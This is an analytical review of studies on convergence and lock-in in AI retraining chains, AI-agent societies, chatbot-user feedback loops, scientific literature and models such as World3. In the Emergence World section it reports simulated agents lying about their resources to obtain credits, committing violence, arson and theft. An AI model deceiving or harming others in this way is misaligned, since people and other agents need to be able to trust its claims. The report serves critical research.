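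### Models retrained on their own text

A conversation can't continue forever, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Retraining avoids this limit because each generation of a model learns from text the previous one wrote, as in the chains of human learners.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran such chains for ten generations with two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. They repeated every chain five times with different random seeds. Both models date from 2023 and are small by 2026 standards, so the figures may not apply to current models.

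The language became simpler and more regular. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. Rare ones such as "wrung" gave way to "wringed" by the third generation, while common ones such as "went" mostly survived. The rarest sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common.

The five LLaMA-2 chains also became more alike. Guo and colleagues measured the difference between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they differ. The divergence fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over the ten generations. The researchers conclude that the chains were converging on a well-defined attractor. They interpret this attractor as the model's built-in bias about language, as the theorem on iterated learning would suggest.

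But chains can stay close together while all of them are still moving, just as five runners can be level with each other in the middle of a race. To estimate when the changes would end, Guo and colleagues assumed that the change per generation shrinks exponentially:

Δ_n = Δ_0 e^(−0.18n)

On this curve, a chain has completed 1 − e^(−0.18n) of its total change after n generations, which is 83% after ten and 95% after 17. The 95% figure is an extrapolation, because the data end at generation ten. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues put the final state at generation 25 to 30.

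The paper's own measurements fit the curve poorly. The share of regular verb forms in English rose as fast over the last three generations (from 0.80 to 0.87) as over the first three (from 0.62 to 0.69), whereas the curve implies a later rise of only about 0.02. A measure of how systematically sentence structure reflects meaning was also still falling, from 0.38 to 0.31 over the last three generations. The rise in regular forms must eventually slow because a share can't exceed 1, but that limit comes from the scale and applies to any steadily rising share.

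Comparing chains that start from different texts gives better evidence of convergence. One set of chains began with ordinary text and another with perfectly regular artificial text. By the tenth generation, the first set's score for systematic structure had fallen from 0.41 to 0.31, and the second set's from 0.52 to 0.33. The gap had shrunk from 0.11 to 0.02, although both scores were still falling.

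The end state also depends on how the text is selected. In some chains, Guo and colleagues kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover and summarise their content. The same measure then stood at 0.48 after ten generations. Keeping a random 70% made almost no difference, so the effect came from selecting clear passages rather than from having less text. Developers who filter their training data or add new human writing are running a different process from the unfiltered chains, and it won't necessarily end in the same state.

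### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town where AI agents can run out of resources and die, neither of which can happen in the conversations or the retraining chains. Each agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by moving to a building, sending a message or stealing. The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Agents keep diaries and records of their relationships, and they can pass laws at the town hall with 70% of the vote. They die if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them.

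Akkil and colleagues compared five worlds, each with ten agents, over 15 days. The agents had the same roles, rules and starting resources in every world, and only the underlying model differed.

| World | Survivors after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | No violence or theft, constant voting |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Violence and arson, all dead within four days |
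| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Lively debate, with crime throughout |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Little crime, no votes and little cooperation |
| All four models mixed | 3 | 15 | Heavy voting, disagreement and some crime |

Survival alone would give a misleading picture of these differences. Claude's agents approved 98% of what they voted on and committed no recorded crimes, but they were the most dishonest by one measure. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged others for credits, the town's currency, while falsely claiming to have none.

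Akkil and colleagues say that the five worlds converged on "qualitatively distinct attractor states". The comparison can't support this, because all five started from the same conditions and differed in their model. It shows that the choice of model affects what happens to a society. Finding a basin of attraction would require starting the same model from different conditions, such as half the resources or agents who already distrust each other, and seeing which worlds ended up alike.

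They also say that outcomes cluster around a small number of attractors instead of lying along a continuum. Five worlds with five different descriptions can't show a cluster. A better test would vary the mixture gradually, from ten Claude agents and no Grok agents to the reverse, with many runs of each mixture. It would suggest a boundary between two outcomes if the number of survivors dropped suddenly from ten to zero at some mixture, while a steady decline would count against one.

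The strongest part of their case is that they ran each set-up several times and report a consistent general outcome, though the numbers varied. However, they show only one representative run for each world and don't say how many runs they did or how closely the runs agreed. If a world had three runs and all ended alike, a flat prior would give a 4 in 5 chance that the next would too, so exceptions could still be fairly common.

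The agents received real New York weather and news and could use the internet. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to attribute long-run behaviour to the agents' effects on each other. The five worlds had the same weather and news schedules, so the comparison between them was fair, but a society that looks steady might depend on some steady feature of its news feed. Akkil and colleagues can test this by switching the live feeds off.

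The time limit matters most for the worlds that survived. Under the flat prior used earlier for long-lived states, a society that has lasted 15 days has an even chance of lasting another 15 and a 4% chance of lasting another year. The three survivors in the mixed world might have been a stable remnant, or they might have died out the following week. The empty Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds, by contrast, would stay empty forever, but only because the designers' rules require a vote of living agents to create new ones.

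Akkil and colleagues report no test of whether any of these five worlds returned to its earlier state after a shock, although the platform can stage shocks, including sudden shortages, phishing attacks and an agent that turns against the others. The closest thing to such a test was unplanned. After several deaths in the mixed world, the survivors passed a proposal to create a new agent called Lux and published a letter to welcome it. The system marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors were evidently trying to restore their numbers, but we can't tell whether they would have succeeded if the procedure had worked.

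The mixed world also shows that a model's behaviour depends on which other models it is placed with. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a world of only Grok agents and in 0.4% in the mixed world. Copies of one model could differ just as much, so knowing which model an agent runs on is not enough to predict what it will do. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world, two committed 216 of the world's 237 recorded offences and the third committed three. The three agents had different names and roles, and this was a single run, so the gap may have come from their instructions or from early events that happened to escalate.

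### Other long-running AI societies

Some simulations have covered much longer periods. Agentopia (Wang et al., 2026) simulates ten years in the lives of 100 agents. For *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, Luo (2026) built a small version with five agents sharing an apartment and ran it three times. Two runs completed 52 simulated weeks, and the third stopped after 50 because the agents' history had become too long for the model to process.

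In Luo's early tests, the agents began repeating the same paragraphs word for word in their written reflections after three to five weeks. Someone who had seen only these tests might have concluded that small AI societies settle into a fixed routine. But Luo had been asking the agents the same review questions every week, which was probably part of the cause, since the repetition did not appear in later short tests with varied questions.

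Whether the three long runs converged depends on the variable. No agent died in any of them, and every agent's physical health finished between 93 and 100 out of 100. But by week 40, one character's diary summary was mainly about guilt over family and deadlines in one run, avoiding problems by writing in another, and a promised visit in the third. The agreement on health is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the scores can't go above 100 and the same language model that played the characters also set how much their health changed.

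Neither Luo's apartment nor Emergence World replaced any of its original members, so neither can pass the ecologists' test of a complete turnover. The world described in *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, could. Its agents have limited lifespans, compete for food, reproduce, and leave behind texts that later agents can read and change. The researchers report that separate runs developed differently, which they attribute to particular inventions and ways of organising the group. This looks like path dependence. To tell whether the differences are locked in, one would have to run the worlds for many more generations and see whether the differences disappear.

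All these experiments study AI models for their own sake. If ten Claude agents keep voting for 15 days, that is direct evidence about those agents in that town, but not evidence that ten people would do the same. The result could still matter a great deal if companies leave large groups of agents to work together unsupervised. Other researchers use AI agents as stand-ins for people, which requires a separate check against human behaviour. Luo explicitly declines to treat the five agents as a representative population. Ten agents that run on one model are particularly poor substitutes for a human group because they share the same training and may all make the same mistake at once.

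## Records of people using AI

Neither Emergence World nor the retraining chains included people, who might resist an AI's influence or pass their own mistakes on to it. Records of real use can show whether people's ideas are becoming more alike while it is still happening. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that they will. Language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to other people, and learn them again from what those people write. The hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The paper argues for this with a mathematical model, a simulation and a test on real conversations.

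### How trust can fix a false belief

In the model, n people and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown number, μ. In every round each of them takes a new measurement, which equals μ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. After t rounds, a person's own measurements have an average m and a precision p = t/σ². Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher value means more confidence. The person then combines m with the belief that the AI announced in the previous round, which has mean ν_AI and precision q_AI:

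q = p + λ₂ q_AI

ν = (p m + λ₂ q_AI ν_AI) / q

Here ν is the person's combined belief and q its precision. The number λ₂ is people's trust in the AI, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they accept its stated confidence in full. The AI combines its own measurements with everyone's beliefs in the same way, giving each person a trust of λ₁:

q_AI = p + λ₁ (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

When the AI repeats a person's opinion back to them, they treat it as independent evidence and become more confident, and the AI then learns from that added confidence. Each round trip multiplies this double-counted confidence by nλ₁λ₂. If the product is below 1, the double-counted confidence fades and everyone's belief approaches μ. If the product is above 1, the double-counted confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows only in proportion to t, so the earliest measurements dominate forever. With 100 people,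 trust of just over 0.1 in each direction (λ₁ and λ₂) is enough to push the product above 1.

(The theorem as printed is about each person's private average, which would approach μ at any level of trust. The proof is about the combined belief, ν.)

Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, and every run settled on a false value. That value depends on random errors in the early rounds, so this is lock-in rather than convergence.

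However, "false" here means anything other than exactly μ. With 100 people, equal trust in both directions and a product of 1.1, the equations imply that the final belief typically misses μ by only about 2% of σ. The resistance to new evidence is more worrying than the size of the error. A measurement from round 101 ends up with less than 1% of the weight of one from round 1, so later measurements could hardly correct a bias shared by the early ones.

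The threshold is also easy to cross only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/n and the product would be λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so we can't assume that the condition holds for a chatbot with millions of users without measuring both kinds of trust.

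### A hundred simulated users

The simulation uses opinions instead of numbers. Its 100 agents all ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, and started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on one of four topics, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", run on the same model, that had summarised all their opinions. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 represented two extreme stances.

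On all four topics the agents ended close together, near 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for instance, their average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report that the agents consistently moved to an extreme across eight runs.

The mathematical model doesn't explain this result. Its combined beliefs are weighted averages, which would have brought a group split evenly between two camps to somewhere near the middle. The push to an extreme may have come from a bias in GPT-4.1 nano, which was used for every agent and the authority. One could test this by starting one set of runs with most agents near 0.1 and another with most near 0.9. If both sets ended at 0.9, GPT-4.1 nano's bias would be determining the outcome. If they ended in different places, that would suggest lock-in. Qiu and colleagues say that future simulations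 should give the agents new evidence.

### Real conversations and new versions of GPT

WildChat is a log of conversations on a website that relayed people's messages to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 that looked automated, then used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts. A clustering program arranged these in a hierarchy, with specific concepts at the bottom and broader groups above them. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

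They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages with

D = 1 − log E[ |T| / |T_uv| ] / log |T|

where |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |T_uv| is the number in the smallest group that contains both u and v, two concepts drawn at random from the messages. E is the average over such pairs. D is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if the smallest shared group always had 1,000 members, D would be 0.5.

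This measure reacts strongly to repetition. If all the concepts in the messages are unrelated but one accounts for a tenth of all mentions, about 1% of pairs will be identical, which is enough to lower D from 1 to 0.33. A big news story or a few very active users could therefore produce a large fall. D also measures which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. If everybody started arguing about abortion, D would fall even if they disagreed more than ever.

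Qiu and colleagues first predicted that diversity would fall over time. For moral, political and religious concepts, it fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. They suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but concede that this wouldn't fully explain the difference.

They also predicted that the trend would bend downwards whenever a new version of a model replaced the old one. They fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then compared the slopes at the switch date. Most other influences change gradually, so they shouldn't cause a sudden bend. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches with enough data. The evidence was weaker for the last GPT-3.5 switch, where only two of six diversity measures showed a significant downward bend and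 one pointed the other way.

The most useful check follows the same people, which helps to rule out a change in who was using the site. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity were lower after more updates, but only two of the declines were significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). On those two measures, each update lowered diversity by about a seventh of the standard deviation of the regression's residuals. The decline in the main measure was not significant (p = 0.07). The six measures describe overlapping sets of conversations, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

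Even a real bend at a switch date could have a cause other than a feedback loop. Exams or an election could begin in the same week. People might bring different tasks to a version that writes better code, or stop asking about politics if it refuses more often. OpenAI's documentation also listed September 2021 as the general training data cutoff for all the GPT-3.5 versions in the study. Newer opinions from users could have entered these versions only through later fine-tuning, and the study has no record of what that fine-tuning contained.

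An AI company could distinguish between these explanations by randomly giving some users the new version and leaving others with the old one over the same period, so that news and holidays affected both groups equally. A third group would get a version with the new style and abilities but no training on recent text from users. If diversity fell only in the group whose model was trained on that text, the loop would be the likely cause. Comparing conversations about the same kind of task would show whether people's views had changed or only what they used the AI for.

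To test for lock-in, the company would then have to put everyone back on the old version and wait. If diversity recovered within a month, the fall would have been a temporary response to the product. Asking users their opinions directly would also help, as would showing some of them good evidence against a view that had become common. Qiu and colleagues also call for randomised trials, and suggest that researchers outside the companies could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

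### Whether science is narrowing

Scientific papers provide a much longer record than chat logs. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. They converted each paper into an embedding, p_i, as Ko and Geiping did with debate replies. They then drew random batches of 1,000 papers and calculated each batch's "knowledge extent",

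KE = max |p_i − c|

which is the distance from the batch's centre, c, to its farthest paper. The median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues interpret as crowding around popular problems. On the other hand, the papers citing a given AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing a non-AI paper.

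This comparison shows that AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers, not that science as a whole is "contracting", as headlines have claimed. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't reduce the range they cover together. Science would narrow only if AI papers replaced more varied work, and they made up only 0.75% of the total. Most of them also used techniques such as image recognition, so they are poor evidence about people and chatbots learning from each other.

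*When AI Meets Science* (2026) offers some evidence that AI concentrates research on popular topics more than other specialised methods do. In most fields, the five most popular topics accounted for a share about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based works than among other works, whereas works using other methods were about as varied as works that reported no method. Hao and colleagues think this is because AI draws scientists to areas with plenty of data. If so, the concentration might ease as people collect data in other areas.

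Studies that follow science over time disagree about whether it is narrowing. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) checked 26,400 papers in eight fields for passages that closely resembled earlier work in meaning. They compared each paper with 3,000 others from the previous five years, so the growth of the literature couldn't inflate the result. The share of text with a match averaged 0.432% in 2015–2020 and reached 1.343% in 2025, about three times as much. But the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can't have started it.

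Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found no general narrowing of vocabulary in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers differed. The average difference stayed almost flat in mathematics and physics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since long before ChatGPT, and did so more slowly after 2022. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge faster after 2022, but most of the apparent change came from standard passages about licensing and authors' contributions. Once they removed 105 stock phrases, the change in trend was no longer significant. They had only three years of data after 2022, so they could easily have missed a moderate change.

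Both results can be right, because more papers now closely resemble another paper while the literature as a whole remains about as varied as before. In 2025, Doron-Arad and Mossel found matching passages in 1,310 of 7.2 million pairs of papers, or about one pair in 5,500. An increase on that scale would hardly affect the average difference between randomly chosen papers.

There is even evidence that scientists are broadening their research. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average number of fields in which each published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the earlier trend. The share entering a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. The difference between a paper's references and its author's recent ones shrank between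 2011 and 2022, then began to grow.

Scientists can each work across more fields without science as a whole covering more ground. If a biologist and an engineer both start working on biology and engineering, they become more alike but together cover the same two fields as before. Zheng and colleagues partly address this by showing that papers in major fields also became less concentrated in a few topics. They can't attribute the change to AI, because the scientists whose later writing showed the most signs of AI already worked across more fields before 2023. The gap between them and other scientists then widened, so AI may have helped people who were already inclined to explore.

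The evidence on writing style is also mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, found that vocabulary had become 18.9% more diverse, but the use of shared four-word phrases in 2021–2025 was about a tenth above its level in the previous decade. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a program could guess scientists' native languages from their English. The program's accuracy score fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the three periods studied. Most of the fall came before chatbots, around the time machine translation improved in 2016, so data starting in 2022 could have made an older trend look new. The later decline was not statistically significant.

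Research funding may be a better place to look for a feedback loop. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that proposals to two US agencies tended to be more similar to work the agencies had recently funded when they made heavier use of these models. If the agencies favoured such proposals, and later applicants used models trained on the winning ones, each round of funding would make the next more like it. To establish this, researchers would need to follow the same agencies through several rounds and see whether unusual proposals became steadily rarer.

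At least one kind of convergence has already started to reverse. Bekkerman and colleagues identified 796 words, such as "underscore", whose use in papers surged after 2022, and 71 others that rose and then fell. "Delve", the best-known sign of AI writing, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, probably because developers changed their models and writers learned to avoid it. A researcher whose data ended in 2024 would have seen only the rise. Political and moral beliefs may be much harder to dislodge than a word people have started to mock.

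## Computer models of societies and when to believe them

Records of AI use cover only a few years, but a computer model of a society can simulate centuries in seconds. Researchers can also start the model from a thousand different conditions and see where each run ends. This makes it easy to find an attractor in the model, but it is still much harder to find out whether the society itself has one.

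### Code, fit and prediction

Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, give the standard engineering terms. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Calibration means adjusting the model's parameters to bring its output closer to known data. Validation means checking how well the model represents the world for its intended use. If that use is prediction, the model must be checked against facts that nobody used to build or adjust it.

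A program can produce a false attractor even if its equations are right. A simple program for the earlier two-attractor system, dx/dt = x − x³, moves forward in steps of length h and calculates each new value as x + h(x − x³). With h = 0.1, a run that starts at 0.5 settles at 1, as it should. With h = 1.1, it ends up alternating forever between about 0.81 and 1.12, and it returns to that cycle after a small push. The long step alone causes the cycle, so rerunning the program with a shorter one would expose the error.

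A correct program can still fit the data for the wrong reasons. Suppose a modeller has to match a population that grew by 2% a year. A birth rate of 4% and a death rate of 2% fit perfectly, but so do 3% and 1%. When different settings fit the same data equally well, modellers call it equifinality. If a new medicine then halves the death rate, growth rises to 3% a year with the higher pair of rates and to 2.5% with the lower pair. After a century, the population is 19 times as large with the higher pair and 12 times as large with the lower. A longer record of total population before the medicine would not have shown which pair was right, because both pairs produce the same totals, but a record of deaths would have.

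Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, warn that parameters with little effect on a model's fit can become critical to its predictions under new conditions. They recommend choosing some parameter values, generating artificial data with them, and then trying to recover the values from the data. If the fitting procedure fails this test, its estimates from real data deserve little trust.

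### Can anyone verify a model of an open system?

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean proving the model true, which is much stronger than checking its code. Such a proof requires a closed system, as in mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. A model of groundwater is open because geologists can measure the rock at only a few points, and their measurements depend on further assumptions.

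A good match with data doesn't prove that a model is correct. Suppose someone promises to stay at home if it rains. Finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because they may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, a model can match the data because two of its errors cancel out.

Some modellers divide their data in two, fit the model to one part and test it on the other. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the model usually does poorly on the test and the modellers then adjust it again, so the test data become part of the calibration. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Even a model that matches past data without this adjustment may become inaccurate later, because small errors grow. Two populations that start at the same size and grow at 2% and 2.1% a year differ by 5% after 50 years, which could easily pass for measurement error, but by a factor of 2.7 after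 1,000 years.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions can confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable, especially if the predictions are numerous and varied. Sornette and colleagues reply that the impossibility of proof is not new, since statisticians have long known that a test can fail to reject a hypothesis but can't prove it. They propose building trust in a model through repeated tests and giving more credit for new kinds of test than for repeats of old ones.

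The two groups disagree less than their language suggests, and the reply is right about most of science. But it depends on being able to test predictions repeatedly. A weather forecaster can do that every day, but somebody who models what civilisations do over a thousand years would wait that long for each result, so they have to test the model on the past or test its parts separately.

### World3 and The Limits to Growth

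The best-known model of a whole civilisation began with Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) dates the start of global modelling to his World2 model, published in *World Dynamics* in 1971. Donella Meadows and her colleagues developed World2 into World3 and used it for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome that presented 12 scenarios for 1900 to 2100.

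World3 has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who have children 15 to 30 years later. More industrial capital produces more output, some of which goes into building more capital. Other loops limit growth. For example, a larger population leads to more industry, which causes pollution, and pollution reduces the food supply.

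In the "business as usual" scenario, growth continues until resources become scarce. Industrial output then falls, which leaves less to invest in farming. Food production drops and the death rate rises. Meadows and her colleagues call this pattern overshoot and collapse.

A simplified calculation shows why extra resources only delay the collapse. Suppose the world has enough resources for 250 years at the current rate of use, but use grows by 3% a year. The stock then lasts ln(1 + 0.03 × 250)/0.03, or about 71 years. Doubling the stock extends this to only 92 years. In World3, the scenario with twice the resources (BAU2) still ends in collapse, but the cause is pollution. A "comprehensive technology" scenario has much cleaner industry and higher crop yields, and its declines come later. In the "stabilized world" scenario, population, industrial production and resource use all level off.

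Economists attacked the approach immediately. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus complained that Forrester hadn't based World2's relationships on data. Critics also said that World3 left out the effect of prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find a substitute.

In 1976, Vermeulen and de Jongh tested how sensitive World3 was to changes in its parameters. Edmonds and Gershenson cite this test in *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) as showing that some parameters affected the results so strongly that modellers had to tune them. Edmonds and Gershenson regard World3 as a model of ideas about the world, which people presented as if it could make predictions.

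Defenders answer that the exact dates never mattered and that overshoot and collapse appears under many different settings. This is a reasonable defence against complaints about any single parameter, but all those runs use the same equations. If industry in the model needs a finite resource, it can't grow forever under any settings. Testing that assumption requires a different model, such as one in which solar power replaces coal.

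### Comparing World3 with the data

*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Graham Turner, 2008) was the first of a series of detailed comparisons. Turner checked the 1972 scenarios against data for 1970–2000 and found that the business-as-usual scenario fitted best. He reached the same conclusion in later updates.

In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), Gaya Herrington, writing as Branderhorst, compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2005 version of the World3 model, using three measures of error. The second business-as-usual scenario (BAU2) and the comprehensive technology scenario fitted best, and the stabilized world scenario fitted worst. However, all four followed the data fairly closely, and for several variables they didn't differ much until after 2020. Herrington therefore couldn't tell whether the world was heading for the sharp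 decline in BAU2 or the moderate one in comprehensive technology, and she warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

If two scenarios give the same figures until 2020, data from before 2020 can't favour either of them, however accurate. Headlines about the world being "on track for collapse" tended to miss this. The fit also can't show that the stabilized scenario is permanently out of reach. The journal version, *Update to limits to growth* (2021), notes that the absolute differences between the data and that scenario were often still small.

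Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went a step further and adjusted the model. They measured its error with the normalised root mean square deviation,

NRMSD = √[Σ(model − data)² / N] / [Σ data / N]

where N is the number of years. This is the typical size of the error divided by the average of the data. If the world's population averaged 6 billion over the period, a score of 0.018 would mean a typical error of about 110 million.

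The researchers chose 35 parameters that could be adjusted and compared the model's output with eight data series, mostly covering 50 years. A program varied the parameters, kept the set with the lowest error and repeated the process. The total error, which gives more weight to the more reliable series, fell by 18%.

| Series | Business as usual | BAU2 | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
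| Industrial output | 0.806 | 1.546 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 0.991 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.387 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 1.010 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| **Weighted total** | **0.3318** | **0.3474** | **0.2719** |

Compared with business as usual, the fit improved for five series and worsened for food, resources and human welfare. The error for welfare doubled, which matters because most people would take "collapse" to mean a fall in human welfare.

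Nebel and colleagues compared yearly percentage changes for food, industry, services, pollution and resources, because the model and the data use different units for these five series. For pollution, for instance, the model has a general measure, while the data are concentrations of carbon dioxide. On this comparison, a forecast of no change would score at least 1, because its error each year would equal the whole change. The recalibrated score of 1.108 for food may be no better than that. Population has an excellent score in every scenario, but its level is comparatively easy to match because it is a large number that changes slowly.

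Thirty-five adjustable parameters are also a lot for eight series. Three numbers are often enough to describe a smooth curve over 50 years, so eight such curves might contain only about 24 numbers' worth of information. Two of the fitted values are signs of trouble. Fitting raised the share of working-age people who work from 0.75 to 1.02, which is impossible, and the delay before persistent pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. A 50-year record contains very little evidence about a 116-year delay, yet the longer delay helped to move the pollution peak about 50 years later.

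Starting the search from different values produced different parameter sets with similar errors, another example of equifinality. When the search started from the original stock of resources, the fitted stock was slightly smaller. When it started from twice that stock, the fitted value fell between the original and doubled amounts, and the fit was slightly better. All these versions still ended in overshoot and collapse, which is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one particular set of parameter values.

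### Why fitting the rise doesn't test the fall

The fall in industrial output in World3 depends on relationships that hardly matter while output is rising. According to the model's 1974 technical description, industry uses 5% of its capital to obtain resources as long as at least 60% of the original stock remains. The share rises to 10% when half the stock is left, 20% when 40% is left and 50% when 30% is left. This leaves less and less capital for everything else, and output collapses.

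A version of World3 could instead assume that recycling and new energy sources keep the share at 10% however little of the stock is left. It would give exactly the same results as the original until half the resources had gone, so it would fit the earlier data equally well, but extraction costs would never rise steeply. Better data from the growth years, or a better search for parameters, couldn't show which version was right. The 1960 equation in which the world's population becomes infinite in 2026 also fitted past data well.

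Evidence about the later part of the curve would help. Old mining districts that have used up most of their ore could show how costs rise as a deposit runs out, although these districts, unlike the world as a whole, can buy machinery and energy from elsewhere.

Nebel and colleagues accept that the relationships in World3 are valid only for the "rising edge" of its curves, because a society in decline would probably reorganise itself, while the model holds them constant. They see little use in drawing conclusions from the curves after the peak, and say the timing of the peak isn't reliable either. Even so, they describe a collapse beginning between 2024 and 2030.

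Newer data already count against the recalibrated version. When Warm (2026) reran it in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, it projected a steep fall in industrial output in 2025 or earlier, which did not happen. Warm attributes this error to distortions in the data caused by the COVID-19 pandemic and raises the initial stock of resources from 1.3 trillion units to 1.55 trillion, the value that best matches world motor vehicle production. With this change, the model shows industrial output at or near its peak now.

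The slump was a clear prediction beyond the data used to fit the model, and it didn't happen, though this doesn't refute the general idea of limits to growth. Oreskes and colleagues criticised the practice of changing a parameter after a prediction fails. Vehicles are also a narrow substitute for all industrial output, and Warm concedes that three different resource values remain possible, depending on vehicle production in 2026–2028. If nobody adjusts the three versions of the model again, the figures for 2028 will at least be a fair test of them.

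### Simulating the spread of large states

Historians can test a model on past events, including the ends of empires. In 2013, Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie and two colleagues simulated the spread of large states across Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Madge, Colavizza and colleagues rebuilt the simulation and tested it further in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019).

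The map is divided into squares 100 kilometres wide, each of them desert, steppe or farmland. Every farming square begins as its own polity. Military technology starts next to the steppe, where horse warfare developed, and spreads from there. In each two-year step, squares may attack neighbours at random. Polities are more likely to win if they are larger or have more "ultrasocial" traits. These are institutions that help large numbers of unrelated people cooperate. The winner takes over the square and may impose its traits on it, which becomes more likely as military technology spreads. Without this pressure from war, the traits tend to disappear. Polities can also break up, and large ones with few ultrasocial traits do so most often.

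Turchin and his colleagues compared the simulation's results with a historical map of how often each square belonged to a large state. They counted a state as large if it covered at least 100,000 square kilometres for a century or more. The simulation explained 65% of the variation between squares. When they removed the effect of elevation, the figure fell to 48%. The model lost its predictive power when military technology began in random places or at the same level everywhere.

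These comparisons are a strength because they show which assumptions the fit depends on. But Turchin and his colleagues chose some parameters by trying many values and keeping those that best matched the same historical map, so the 65% partly reflects this calibration. The result would be stronger evidence if they had fitted the model to one continent and used it to predict another.

Madge and colleagues first checked that their own program gave similar results. The table shows the share of variation explained in each period, including results for a version in which polities preferred to attack weaker neighbours.

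| Version | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 65% | 48% |
| Rebuilt | 66% | 66% | 49% |
| Rebuilt, weaker neighbours attacked more often | 22% | 39% | 26% |

They then tested the model against facts that the original team hadn't tried to match. The simulated map of large states explained 50% to 75% of the variation in where people lived, based on records of city populations. This is proper validation, although good farmland attracts both cities and empires, so a map of soil quality might predict population nearly as well. Across the whole map, simulated attacks predicted recorded battles poorly. Within Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, where the records are better, they typically explained 10% to 40% of the variation.

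The model's sizes for individual states were badly wrong. In the area of the Roman Empire, single squares and other small polities usually outnumbered and outweighed the large ones. Madge and colleagues attribute this to each polity's chance of breaking up, which is at least 5% in every two-year step. At that rate, a polity lasts at most 40 years on average, compared with about 220 for the ancient empires in Arbesman's sample. A model can be right about where empires tend to form but badly wrong about how long they last, and it must be right about both to support an attractor claim.

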